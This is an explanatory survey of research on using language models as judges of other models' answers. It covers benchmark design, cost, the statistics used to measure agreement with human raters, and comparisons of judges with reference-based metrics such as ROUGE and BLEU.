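*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Arena-Hard, a benchmark designed to separate strong models from each other. GPT-4 Turbo selected challenging prompts from 200,000 in Chatbot Arena, based on seven qualities such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. The judge writes its own answer to each prompt before comparing two models' answers. It compares each pair in both orders, so testing one model takes 1,000 judgements, which cost about $20 in 2024.

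*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the judge more guidance through a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for each task. Two models wrote the checklists, and people then reviewed them. For example, one user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words about the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. The checklist for that task covers length, language and historical references, among other things. The judge uses it to analyse the answers before giving a verdict.

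The choice of tasks also affects what the scores mean. Lin and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval includes simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and that more than 57% of Arena-Hard's tasks involve coding or debugging. A high score on Arena-Hard is therefore fairly weak evidence of how well a model writes stories or gives advice.

### Why developers use judges

Judges are used partly because they don't need reference answers, which Liu and colleagues note are expensive to collect for each new task. Judges are also easy to reuse. A developer can switch from scoring car-buying advice to scoring cover letters by changing the prompt, whereas BLEU would need new references.

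Judges are also cheap and fast. Li, Miao and colleagues measured the cost and typical response time of several judges in 2026, with each judge returning only a verdict and probabilities:

| Judge | Cost of 1,000 judgements | Median time per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | $12.18 | 1.89 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 0.55 seconds |
| JEV | $0.044 | 0.15 seconds |

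At the 80 cents per judgement that Lyu and colleagues paid, 1,000 human judgements would cost $800 and take about 50 hours of work. Even GPT-6 Astra is about 65 times cheaper. But a million judgements by GPT-6 Astra would still cost about $12,000, and developers have to pay for judging again with every new version of a model.

Longer prompts and explanations cost more. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) gives a cost of about 1.4 cents for a GPT-4.1 call with 3,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. With the most expensive models, the saving over human annotators can almost disappear. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers a simpler task, labelling the opinions in a text. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about 36 cents per example if it used 10,000 tokens, while three crowdworkers together cost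 41 pence. A model running on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent.

Zheng and colleagues list explanations as another advantage of LLM judges, but an example in their own results shows that these can be unreliable. GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred the first, saying it was more detailed and covered more topics. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 preferred the other answer and gave the same reasons.

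### How common judges are, and how often researchers check them

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. Over the whole period, the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, so judges are now more common than human raters. The share using automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE stayed at about 95%, so researchers have mostly added judges to the older metrics rather than replacing them.

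It is less clear that judges have replaced human evaluators. After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers using an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to include human evaluation.

Of the 3,334 papers Yang and colleagues examined, 679 used an LLM judge, and only 254 of those (37.4%) compared it with human judgement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff misreport the share as fewer than 8%, a figure that comes from dividing by all 3,334 papers, most of which had no judge. The counts of papers are approximate because a language model classified them, though its classifications matched human ones in 88.9% of a sample of 90 papers.

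Even so, more than 60% of the papers that used a judge gave no such evidence. In 179 of them, the researchers also collected human ratings but did not report how the judge's ratings compared with them. In about three quarters of these papers, the judge and the human raters assessed at least one of the same criteria, so the researchers could usually have made the comparison without collecting more data.

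## How is the reliability of an evaluator measured?

Researchers use several statistics to compare an evaluator's verdicts with people's, and the same evaluator can look much more reliable on one than on another. For example, an LLM judge that agrees with people on 85% of answer pairs might score 0.70 or 0.48 on another common statistic, depending on whether the researchers count the pairs that people called a tie.

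### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The agreement rate is the share of items on which an evaluator gives the same verdict as people. Some of this agreement is due to chance. A judge that chose between two answers by tossing a coin would agree with people about half the time. If ties were allowed and all three verdicts were equally common, a judge that picked verdicts at random would agree with them a third of the time.

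Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose people and a judge each choose answer A half the time. By chance, both would choose A in 25% of cases and both would choose B in another 25%, so $p_e$ is 0.5. An agreement rate of 85% then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70.

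*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, gives a similar real example. Six people and an LLM judge decided whether responses broke a particular rule. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

For the same agreement rate, kappa is much lower when one label is far more common than the other. If people and the judge each accept 90% of answers, $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. A judge that accepted every answer would agree with people 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

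This correction can also mislead when the correct label is always the same. RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Norman and colleagues point out that if the better answer always comes first, every judge gets a kappa of 0, however accurate it is. When they randomised the order, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement in a similar way, and alpha also works with more than two raters and with graded scales. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) shows why this correction is useful. In the study, 11 language models marked the answers that nine models, some of them also judges, gave to 400 trivia questions. Some judges agreed with people on more than 90% of answers overall, yet their score for a particular model differed from the human score by more than 10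 percentage points. When Scott's pi was above 0.80, the scores differed by at most about 5 points.

### Rank correlation and ties

When an evaluator gives scores, researchers often check whether it ranks answers in the same order as people. Spearman correlation compares the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau is calculated from the number of answer pairs where the evaluator and people agree on which is better (concordant pairs, $C$) and the number where they disagree (discordant pairs, $D$). In its simplest form, tau is $C - D$ divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1.

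Researchers can calculate these correlations for single answers or for the average scores of whole models. Correlations for model averages are usually higher because averaging cancels out random errors. One method that Thakur and colleagues tested just checked whether a response contained a reference answer. Its Scott's pi was only 0.64, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99.

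Ties make rank correlations harder to compare. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) studied evaluators of machine translation. People gave equal scores to 42% to 53% of translation pairs, mostly because neither translation had any errors. GPT-4 gave equal scores to 47% to 70% of pairs, depending on the languages. Metric-X and COMET-22, two trained metrics that give decimal scores, did so for fewer than 1.5%.

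Versions of Kendall's tau differ in how they treat ties, and the choice of version can change whether a judge or a metric ranks higher. The table gives the ranks of four of the 18 evaluators on translations from English to German. The first version of tau adjusts for ties by both people and the evaluator. The second ignores pairs that people tied, but counts any other tie by the evaluator as an error.

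| Evaluator | Tau adjusted for ties | Tau that penalises ties | Pairwise accuracy with calibrated ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a judge | 1st | 15th | 6th |
| Metric-X | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| COMET-22 | 5th | 2nd | 3rd |
| Always a tie | 17th | 18th | 18th |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend pairwise accuracy, the measure in the last column. It is the share of all pairs that the evaluator either orders correctly or correctly calls a tie. In their example, people give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One evaluator gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong and has an accuracy of 0.93. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It orders the nine untied pairs correctly but misses all six ties, so its accuracy is 0.60. A version of tau that ignores ties altogether would give the second evaluator a perfect 1 and the first only 0.78.

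Pairwise accuracy alone would be unfair to metrics with decimal scores, which almost never give two answers the same score. Tie calibration corrects for this by treating two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. An algorithm tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. The best threshold can change with the data. In Chinese-to-English translation, the threshold chosen on one year's data worked poorly on the next year's, probably because people had rated 23% of pairs as ties in the first year and 41% in the second.

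Accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. In the English-to-German test, calling every pair a tie gave an accuracy of 0.534, and the best evaluator reached only 0.605.

### 21 judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models in March and April 2026. They used MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, and JudgeBench and RewardBench, where one answer is correct or clearly better. They turned off or limited the models' reasoning to make the comparison fair, so the results may understate what the models can do with full reasoning. The table gives each judge's exact match (its agreement rate on pairs that people did not call a tie), followed by its kappa.

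| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 / 0.51 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.85 / 0.49 | 0.96 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.84 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 / 0.47 | 0.66 / 0.28 | 0.89 / 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.81 / 0.41 | 0.65 / 0.29 | 0.83 / 0.62 |

On MT-Bench, exact match is about 0.85 but kappa is only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the whole gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie). That rate is too low to explain the gap, because with an exact match of 0.85 it gives a kappa of 0.78. Even a rate of one half gives 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 0.71, which would mean that one label made up more than 80% of the verdicts, but Norman and colleagues describe the labels as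 balanced.

Ties better explain the gap between exact match and kappa. Exact match leaves out the pairs that people tied, but kappa seems to include them, since the paper lists ties among the three labels for MT-Bench. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement with people fell from 85% to 66% when Zheng and colleagues included ties. If the three verdicts are equally common, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, very close to Norman and colleagues' figure. RewardBench has no ties, and the best judges' kappas on it are about what chance correction alone would produce. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, chance correction alone would give a kappa of 0.886, and the actual kappa is 0.879.

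Chance correction therefore probably accounts for only about 15 of the 37 points between 0.85 and 0.48. Most of the rest seems to come from including tied pairs. The kappa of 0.70 better reflects how well a judge picks the winner when people have a clear preference, while 0.48 also reflects how well it recognises when they have none.

The judges' ranks also changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, a fall of 15 places (the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14). One reason is that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were all between 0.38 and 0.51, so tiny differences could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost identical kappas on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457), but on JudgeBench their kappas were 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606.

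MT-Bench may separate judges so poorly because human raters disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues' raters agreed 63% of the time with ties included, a kappa of about 0.45. Most of the 21 judges were already close to that level.

### The human ceiling

Disagreement between people limits how well any evaluator can agree with them. Suppose, for every pair of answers, 70% of people prefer one and 30% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random would both prefer the popular answer 49% of the time and both prefer the other 9% of the time, so they would agree 58% of the time. An evaluator that always chose the popular answer would agree with the majority 100% of the time, but with a randomly chosen person only 70% of the time, and no evaluator could do better than that 70%.

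An evaluator can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other just by predicting the most popular choice, although researchers often treat that rate as the human ceiling. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and an LLM judge chose the better of two arguments. The judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 56.0% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because one person's unusual taste affects a majority vote less than it affects a single rater's choice.

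A leave-one-out comparison is fairer. Researchers remove one rater from a panel, measure how often that rater agrees with the others, and then measure how often the evaluator agrees with those same remaining raters. The judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* also did well on this test, agreeing with the remaining raters at least as often as the removed person did in 84.1% of comparisons. Lyu and colleagues measured human agreement this way and found an average of 67.0% across all types of instruction. An evaluator that scored 67% on the same test would match the panel about as well as another person would.

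Other studies have found that combining human labels makes LLMs look better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Krippendorff's alpha between LLMs and people was 0.08 higher on average when the researchers compared the LLMs with the human majority instead of individuals. The paper warns that higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, because a majority can overrule a reasonable minority view. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when human raters disagree, combining their labels often makes LLM judges of software tasks appear to match or surpass people.

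The ceiling set by human agreement depends heavily on the items. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer objectively follows the instruction better. Two experts agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs. An agreement rate of 80% would therefore be poor on LLMBar but far above the human rate on MT-Bench with ties included.

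*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a similar contrast in leave-one-out kappas. On PandaLM, a set of answer pairs on many topics, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753, below the 0.920 for people. On a set of answers to technical questions, the best judge's kappa was lower, at 0.620, but above the 0.562 for people.

Researchers have also developed formal tests for whether an LLM can replace a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one for data in which the same people rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to data in which different people rate different items. The newer test repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item and replaces one with the LLM's. The LLM passes if the mixed sets of ratings agree as well as the all-human sets, within a set margin. About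 100 items are often enough.

### When more than one rating is defensible

One person can also find more than one rating reasonable. Suppose a rater has to say whether "Check the brakes" is a helpful answer to the used-car question. The advice is sound but doesn't explain how to check the brakes, so both "yes" and "no" are defensible. A rater who must choose one may do so out of habit. A person who tends to say "yes" when in doubt and a judge that tends to say "no" will appear to disagree even if both would accept either rating.

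*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. It compared the usual forced choice, in which a rater picks one rating, with response sets, in which a rater selects every rating that could reasonably apply. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first of the eight judges when measured against response sets, but seventh against forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first against forced choices, but was 30% worse than Mistral Small at matching human decisions about toxicity.

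Collecting more forced-choice ratings would not solve the problem, because Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't recover the response sets from forced choices unless the instructions say what to do when several ratings fit. One solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it in those cases. In pairwise comparisons, a tie option does the same only if raters know to use it both when the answers are equally good and when either verdict is defensible.

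### Judging the same item again

Unlike reference-based metrics, LLM judges don't always give the same verdict on the same item, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Norman and colleagues had 17 judges judge the same items three to five times at that setting. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench. The lowest was 0.840, for GLM-5 on JudgeBench.

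*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found that judges give inconsistent ratings when run again. Norman and colleagues cite this and another study as showing that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

High consistency is weak evidence that a judge is right. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But their correlations with the average scores of nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average.

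Disagreement between the raters can't explain this, because their scores correlated at 0.967 with each other. However, both judges are small, old models, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is even older and much weaker. Stronger judges may do much better. A metric can have the same problem in a more extreme form. ROUGE-L gives "Check the radio before you buy" a score of 0.83 every time it is run.

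Asking a judge several times and taking a majority vote helps little if it keeps making the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang tried this with Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Some statistics called "reliability" or "consistency" don't measure the judge. KR-20, a statistic from educational testing, shows whether the items on a checklist tend to rank answers in the same way. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated it for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 180 short answers, each with a ten-item checklist. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

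Zhu recommends reporting how often a judge makes each kind of mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Developers can use these figures to find and rewrite the checklist items that cause the errors.

### Changing the judge, the prompt or the scale

A model's score can also change with the judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared 10 judge models in October 2026. The judges were right 96.5% of the time when they marked exam answers against a known correct answer. When they rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, their average scores differed from people's by only 0.11 points.

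The judges differed much more in leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff define as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepts a wrong answer. Switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. If two judges each made mistakes on 3.5% of answers, a leniency gap of that size would put the scores they gave the same model about 4 percentage points apart. That difference could easily reverse the order of two similar models if a different judge scored each one.

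The judge model mattered more overall than the prompt or scale, but those also had an effect. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points out of 7. Scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 gave slightly smaller errors than the two 7-point scales. Asking for less reasoning did not change the marking, perhaps because the judges had the correct answer in the prompt.

None of these tasks involves open-ended instruction following, so the 96.5% accuracy may not hold for advice or stories. The design may also matter more there. Prompt wording barely affected ratings of sentiment but clearly affected ratings of toxicity, on which people also disagreed more.

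A July 2026 study by Yang, Hou and Yang is closer to open-ended instruction following because three of its four datasets consist of answer pairs, including a sample of users' votes from Chatbot Arena. They tested Qwen3 judges of four sizes and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. The only clear improvement was from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, on two of the datasets. From one MiniMax release to the next, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

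No judge was best on every dataset. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar with 90.0%, MiniMax M2.7 on PandaLM with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro on the Chatbot Arena sample with 74.2%. Developers who replace a judge therefore need to compare the new judge's judgments with human judgments on their own kind of task, even if the new judge is a newer version of the same model. They also need to rescore old outputs with the new judge before comparing them with new outputs.

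## Which agrees better with people, LLM judges or reference-based metrics?

A good LLM judge usually agrees with people more often than a reference-based metric does, but its lead is often small and sometimes disappears. Metrics have matched or beaten judges on short and factual answers, when a strong model wrote the references, and when the judge was weak. Judges have had their clearest lead on brainstorming, where good answers vary a lot. The evidence comes from a few studies that compared metrics with judges or reward models using the same human verdicts. None tested a judge newer than the first half of 2025.

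### Short answers and long ones

Doostmohammadi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with ROUGE-L and BERTScore on 15 examples from each of 20 tasks. Fairly small models, with up to 13 billion parameters, answered in English and Swedish. Three people rated the correctness of each answer from 1 to 3. GPT-4 followed the same guidelines, rating each answer once with the reference answer in its prompt and once without. The table gives pairwise accuracy for the English answers, counting both correctly ordered pairs and correctly identified ties.

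| Evaluator | All tasks | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a reference | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 without a reference | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

ROUGE-L ranked second because of the mix of tasks. The averages imply that 13 of the 20 tasks had short answers, and most of those required the model to choose from a few options, for example to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. ROUGE-L came last on tasks with long answers. Even those answers were usually no longer than a sentence or a title, so none of the tasks was as open-ended as a request for car-buying advice.

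All four evaluators did badly on long answers. People gave equal ratings to about 56% of the English pairs, so calling every pair a tie would give a pairwise accuracy of about 0.56 overall. If ties were equally common among long answers, only GPT-4 with a reference beat that, and only slightly. The order on long answers changes slightly under Spearman correlation, which gives no credit for ties: 0.52 for GPT-4 with a reference, 0.45 for BERTScore, 0.37 for ROUGE-L and 0.34 for GPT-4 without a reference.

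The reference helped GPT-4 mainly to recognise wrong answers, which it rated too highly without one. When people gave an answer the lowest rating, GPT-4 agreed with them 88% of the time when it had a reference, but only 65% of the time when it didn't. For answers with the highest rating, the reference made little difference (81% with it and 84% without).

Even with the reference, GPT-4 misjudged some tasks. It gave lower ratings than people on tasks such as writing a title, perhaps because it penalised good titles that differed from the reference. It was also too lenient when the instruction was to reword a question as much as possible, often giving full marks to an answer that only changed "bring" to "take".

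This study probably favours evaluators that use a reference, because the human raters could also see the references. This matters little when only one label is correct. But if a rater marked down a good title because it differed from the reference, ROUGE-L would tend to agree with the rater, while GPT-4 without a reference could not detect that difference.

The results in Swedish were similar, except that ROUGE-L's accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.70, partly because models sometimes replaced the expected label with a synonym, such as "sannolikt" (probable) for "troligt" (likely). GPT-4 with a reference scored 0.82, about the same as in English. The average for GPT-4 without a reference also hardly changed, although Doostmohammadi and colleagues describe it as less reliable in Swedish. It did worse than in English on short answers (0.65) and better on long ones (0.57).

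### From brainstorming to fact checking

Lyu and colleagues hid the reference answers from their raters, which makes the test fairer. For each of 438 instructions, they took answers from four of 32 models and paired each with an answer by Llama 3.1 405B, for a total of 1,752 pairs. They chose two answers longer than Llama's and two shorter, so that length wouldn't give away the better answer. The raters called only 4.9% of pairs a tie.

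The table gives each evaluator's leave-one-out agreement with the raters, as a percentage. ROUGE and the embedding method choose the answer that is more similar to a human-written one. The embedding method measures similarity of meaning with RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was tested with and without the human-written answer in its prompt. The last column gives the same figure for a human rater.

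| Type of instruction | ROUGE | Embeddings | Judge | Judge with reference | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 52.4 | 48.4 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Summarisation | 55.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Classification | 50.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Rewriting | 70.4 | 64.8 | 73.4 | 75.4 | 69.9 |
| Combining several documents | 61.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| Creative and other writing | 58.0 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 66.3 |
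| Extraction | 65.0 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| Open questions | 57.3 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.5 |
| Fact checking | 70.3 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| Calculations from data | 61.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Questions about a passage | 70.3 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 73.0 | 71.9 |
| All | 60.3 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 67.9 | 67.0 |

The judge's largest lead was on brainstorming, where it beat ROUGE by 13 points and embeddings by 17. The embedding method did barely better there than random choice, which scored 46.3%. This is to be expected, since brainstorming includes the car question.

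On questions about a passage, where the right answer is in the text, ROUGE beat the judge that had no reference by 5.5 points. Embeddings also beat that judge by 2 to 3 points on open questions, fact checking and calculations. But each type has only about 160 pairs on average, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

The result for open questions, such as "Do tomatoes contain MSG?", is especially weak evidence for embeddings. Always choosing the shorter answer, regardless of what it said, matched people's choices 61.6% of the time, more often than the judge or any metric in the table.

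Embeddings did as well as the judge on creative and other writing, which included the instruction "Write a poem about tacos". This suggests that metrics don't always fail when many different answers are good. Perhaps many of the worse answers missed the topic or the form. A reference poem about tacos would help to identify those, even though it would be little help in choosing between two competent poems.

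Adding the human-written answer to the prompt raised the judge's agreement with people on seven types of instruction, by an average of 4.8 points, but lowered it on brainstorming, summarisation, open questions and fact checking. With that answer, the judge agreed with people more than either metric did on every type except open questions and fact checking.

Lyu and colleagues also combined the methods, using whichever worked best for each type of task, which raised agreement to 69.4%. This figure is probably too high, because they chose the methods and measured agreement on the same pairs. The approach is still sensible, because the best evaluator varies by task.

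Small design choices mattered almost as much as the choice between a judge and a metric. Agreement was 68.4% when the judge's prompt used the human raters' guidelines and examples, and 65.6% without the examples. That is a difference of 2.8 points, compared with the judge's 3.7-point lead over embeddings without a reference.

### Stronger and weaker judges

The judge in the table was the best of the four that Lyu and colleagues tested. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people 64.8% of the time, GPT-4 59.4%, and the smallest Llama 3.1 model 58.7%. GPT-4 agreed with people slightly less often than ROUGE did and three percentage points less often than embeddings did, so someone who tested only GPT-4 would have concluded that metrics were better.

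A reference raised GPT-4 to 62.6% and GPT-4 Turbo to 66.4%, but the smallest Llama model fell to 56.8%. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be capable enough to use a reference properly.

In *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following*, Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues (2023) found an even larger effect of judge size. They collected 100 documents, including emails, news articles and restaurant reviews, and had GPT-4 write three instructions for each. One instruction was to briefly describe the purpose of an agreement mentioned in an email. Three models answered each instruction, and for each of the 900 answers, at least three people decided whether it followed the instruction.

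Skopek and colleagues used two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model, as judges. Each judge rated every answer seven times, with a few rated examples in the prompt, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The metrics were ROUGE and BLEURT. BLEURT is a small language model trained to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. GPT-4 and the larger PaLM 2 each wrote a set of references. The table gives the chance that an evaluator gives a higher score to an answer that followed the instruction than to one that didn't. Guessing would give 50%.

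| Evaluator | Chance of the right order (%) |
|---|---|
| Larger PaLM 2 as judge | 81.7 |
| ROUGE, references by GPT-4 | 79.5 |
| BLEURT, references by GPT-4 | 78.5 |
| BLEURT, references by larger PaLM 2 | 71.8 |
| ROUGE, references by larger PaLM 2 | 71.1 |
| Smaller PaLM 2 as judge | 67.2 |
| Number of words | 42.2 |

The top three are too close to rank, since each figure has a standard error of nearly two points. But the larger PaLM 2 was clearly more useful as a judge than as a writer of references, scoring about 10 points higher. A developer with a capable model and no references would therefore do better to have the model judge responses directly than to have it write reference answers for a ROUGE comparison.

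How the model was asked for ratings also mattered. When the larger PaLM 2 had to explain its ratings, its score fell to 75.0%. When three copies of it discussed each answer before rating it, the score was 67.1%, no better than the smaller model on its own. The results show that a strong model can still be a mediocre judge, although these are 2023 models and explanations may well help current ones.

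People also rated how well each answer followed its instruction, from 1 to 5. The larger PaLM 2's ratings correlated at 0.605 with the average human rating, compared with 0.474 for ROUGE with GPT-4's references. ROUGE did about as well as the judge at ranking the three answers to the same instruction. Both results are weak evidence, because the raters hardly agreed with each other on this scale (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11, compared with 0.54 for the yes-or-no question).

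### Who wrote the references

ROUGE's agreement with people in that study depended heavily on which model wrote the references. It was higher with GPT-4's references, but the quality of GPT-4's answers may not be the only reason. GPT-3.5 and two versions of PaLM 2 answered the instructions, and people liked GPT-3.5's answers best, judging that 94% of them followed the instruction, against 81% and 85% for the PaLM models. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write in a similar way, ROUGE would score GPT-3.5's answers higher and agree with people partly for that reason.

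With PaLM 2's references, the same kind of similarity would count against ROUGE. Skopek and colleagues found that ROUGE and people chose entirely different winners for 48% of the instructions. In 93.1% of those cases, ROUGE's choice included a PaLM answer. Random choices would often have included one too, because PaLM supplied two of the three answers. But when a version of the larger PaLM 2 was the judge, the corresponding figure was 71.8%, so ROUGE had the stronger tendency to favour the PaLM family.

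Lyu and colleagues saw a related effect when they replaced the human-written references with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. ROUGE and embeddings then agreed with people more often, while the judges agreed less often. Lyu and colleagues think models write in similar styles, which makes their texts easier for simple metrics to compare. A person's answer may be more useful to a judge because it contains something the judge would not have generated.

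The best result for a metric on open-ended requests also used references written by models. In the Chatbot Arena test by Chang and colleagues, BLEU with references from five strong models matched 74.2% of users' choices, while always choosing the longer answer matched 65.1%. When all three metrics used a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU.

That is much higher than the 60.3% for ROUGE in Lyu and colleagues' study, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Chang and colleagues excluded every pair that the user had called a tie. They also did not adjust the lengths of the answers, so choosing the longer answer matched people's choices fairly often in their data, compared with only 43.1% of the time in Lyu and colleagues' data.

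BLEU could benefit from this because of its brevity penalty. Claude's references were on average 1.6 times as long as the answers, so BLEU would usually have penalised the shorter answer more. Some of BLEU's agreement with users probably came from length, but not all of it, since BLEU beat the length rule by nine points and did better than either the brevity penalty or word matching alone.

BLEU's agreement with users also fell as the difference in length between references and answers grew, with a correlation of −0.78 across the models that wrote references. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and BLEU's agreement with users was only 69.5% when it used them. Chang and colleagues suspect that a very long reference contains so many unmatched phrases that they hide the difference between the two answers.

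### Reward models are not prompted judges

Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with two reward models, which are trained on human preferences to give each answer a single number. They did not test prompted LLM judges. The smaller reward model agreed with users 76.7% of the time. Their paper reports 75.6% agreement for the larger one in the introduction but 77.6% in the results. The 77.6% figure is more likely to be right because it appears alongside the other measurements. With that figure, BLEU is 3.4 points behind the larger model, rather than 1.4.

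An average of BLEU and a reward model agreed with users more often than either did alone, so the two seem to measure partly different qualities. In a larger set of 18,219 requests, BLEU's agreement with users came closest to that of the reward models on writing and code. This is surprising for writing, where many different answers can be good, but the gap may be small only because the reward models also predicted those votes poorly.

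This does not show that BLEU is nearly as good as an LLM judge. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested the same two reward models alongside prompted judges, ROUGE and BERTScore. They collected 1,618 questions that call for an answer of a paragraph or more. The English questions came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the Chinese ones from practice exams and postgraduate entrance exams. One English question is why drinking water doesn't make the pain of a kidney stone worse.

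Experts had checked the reference answer to each question. Annotators with relevant training compared 7,323 pairs of answers with the references, and chose the more accurate and complete answer or called a tie. People wrote some of the answers, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B wrote the others. Fan and colleagues made the test hard by pairing answers of similar quality, such as exam answers with close marks. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the annotators'.

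| Evaluator | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 55.5 | 49.7 |
| BERTScore | 54.1 | 52.4 |
| Smaller reward model | 54.4 | 53.6 |
| Larger reward model | 56.0 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.6 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 53.2 |
| o1-mini | 62.9 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| Auto-J 6B, trained as a judge | 66.8 | 51.9 |
| Three other people with doctorates | 83.3 | 76.5 |

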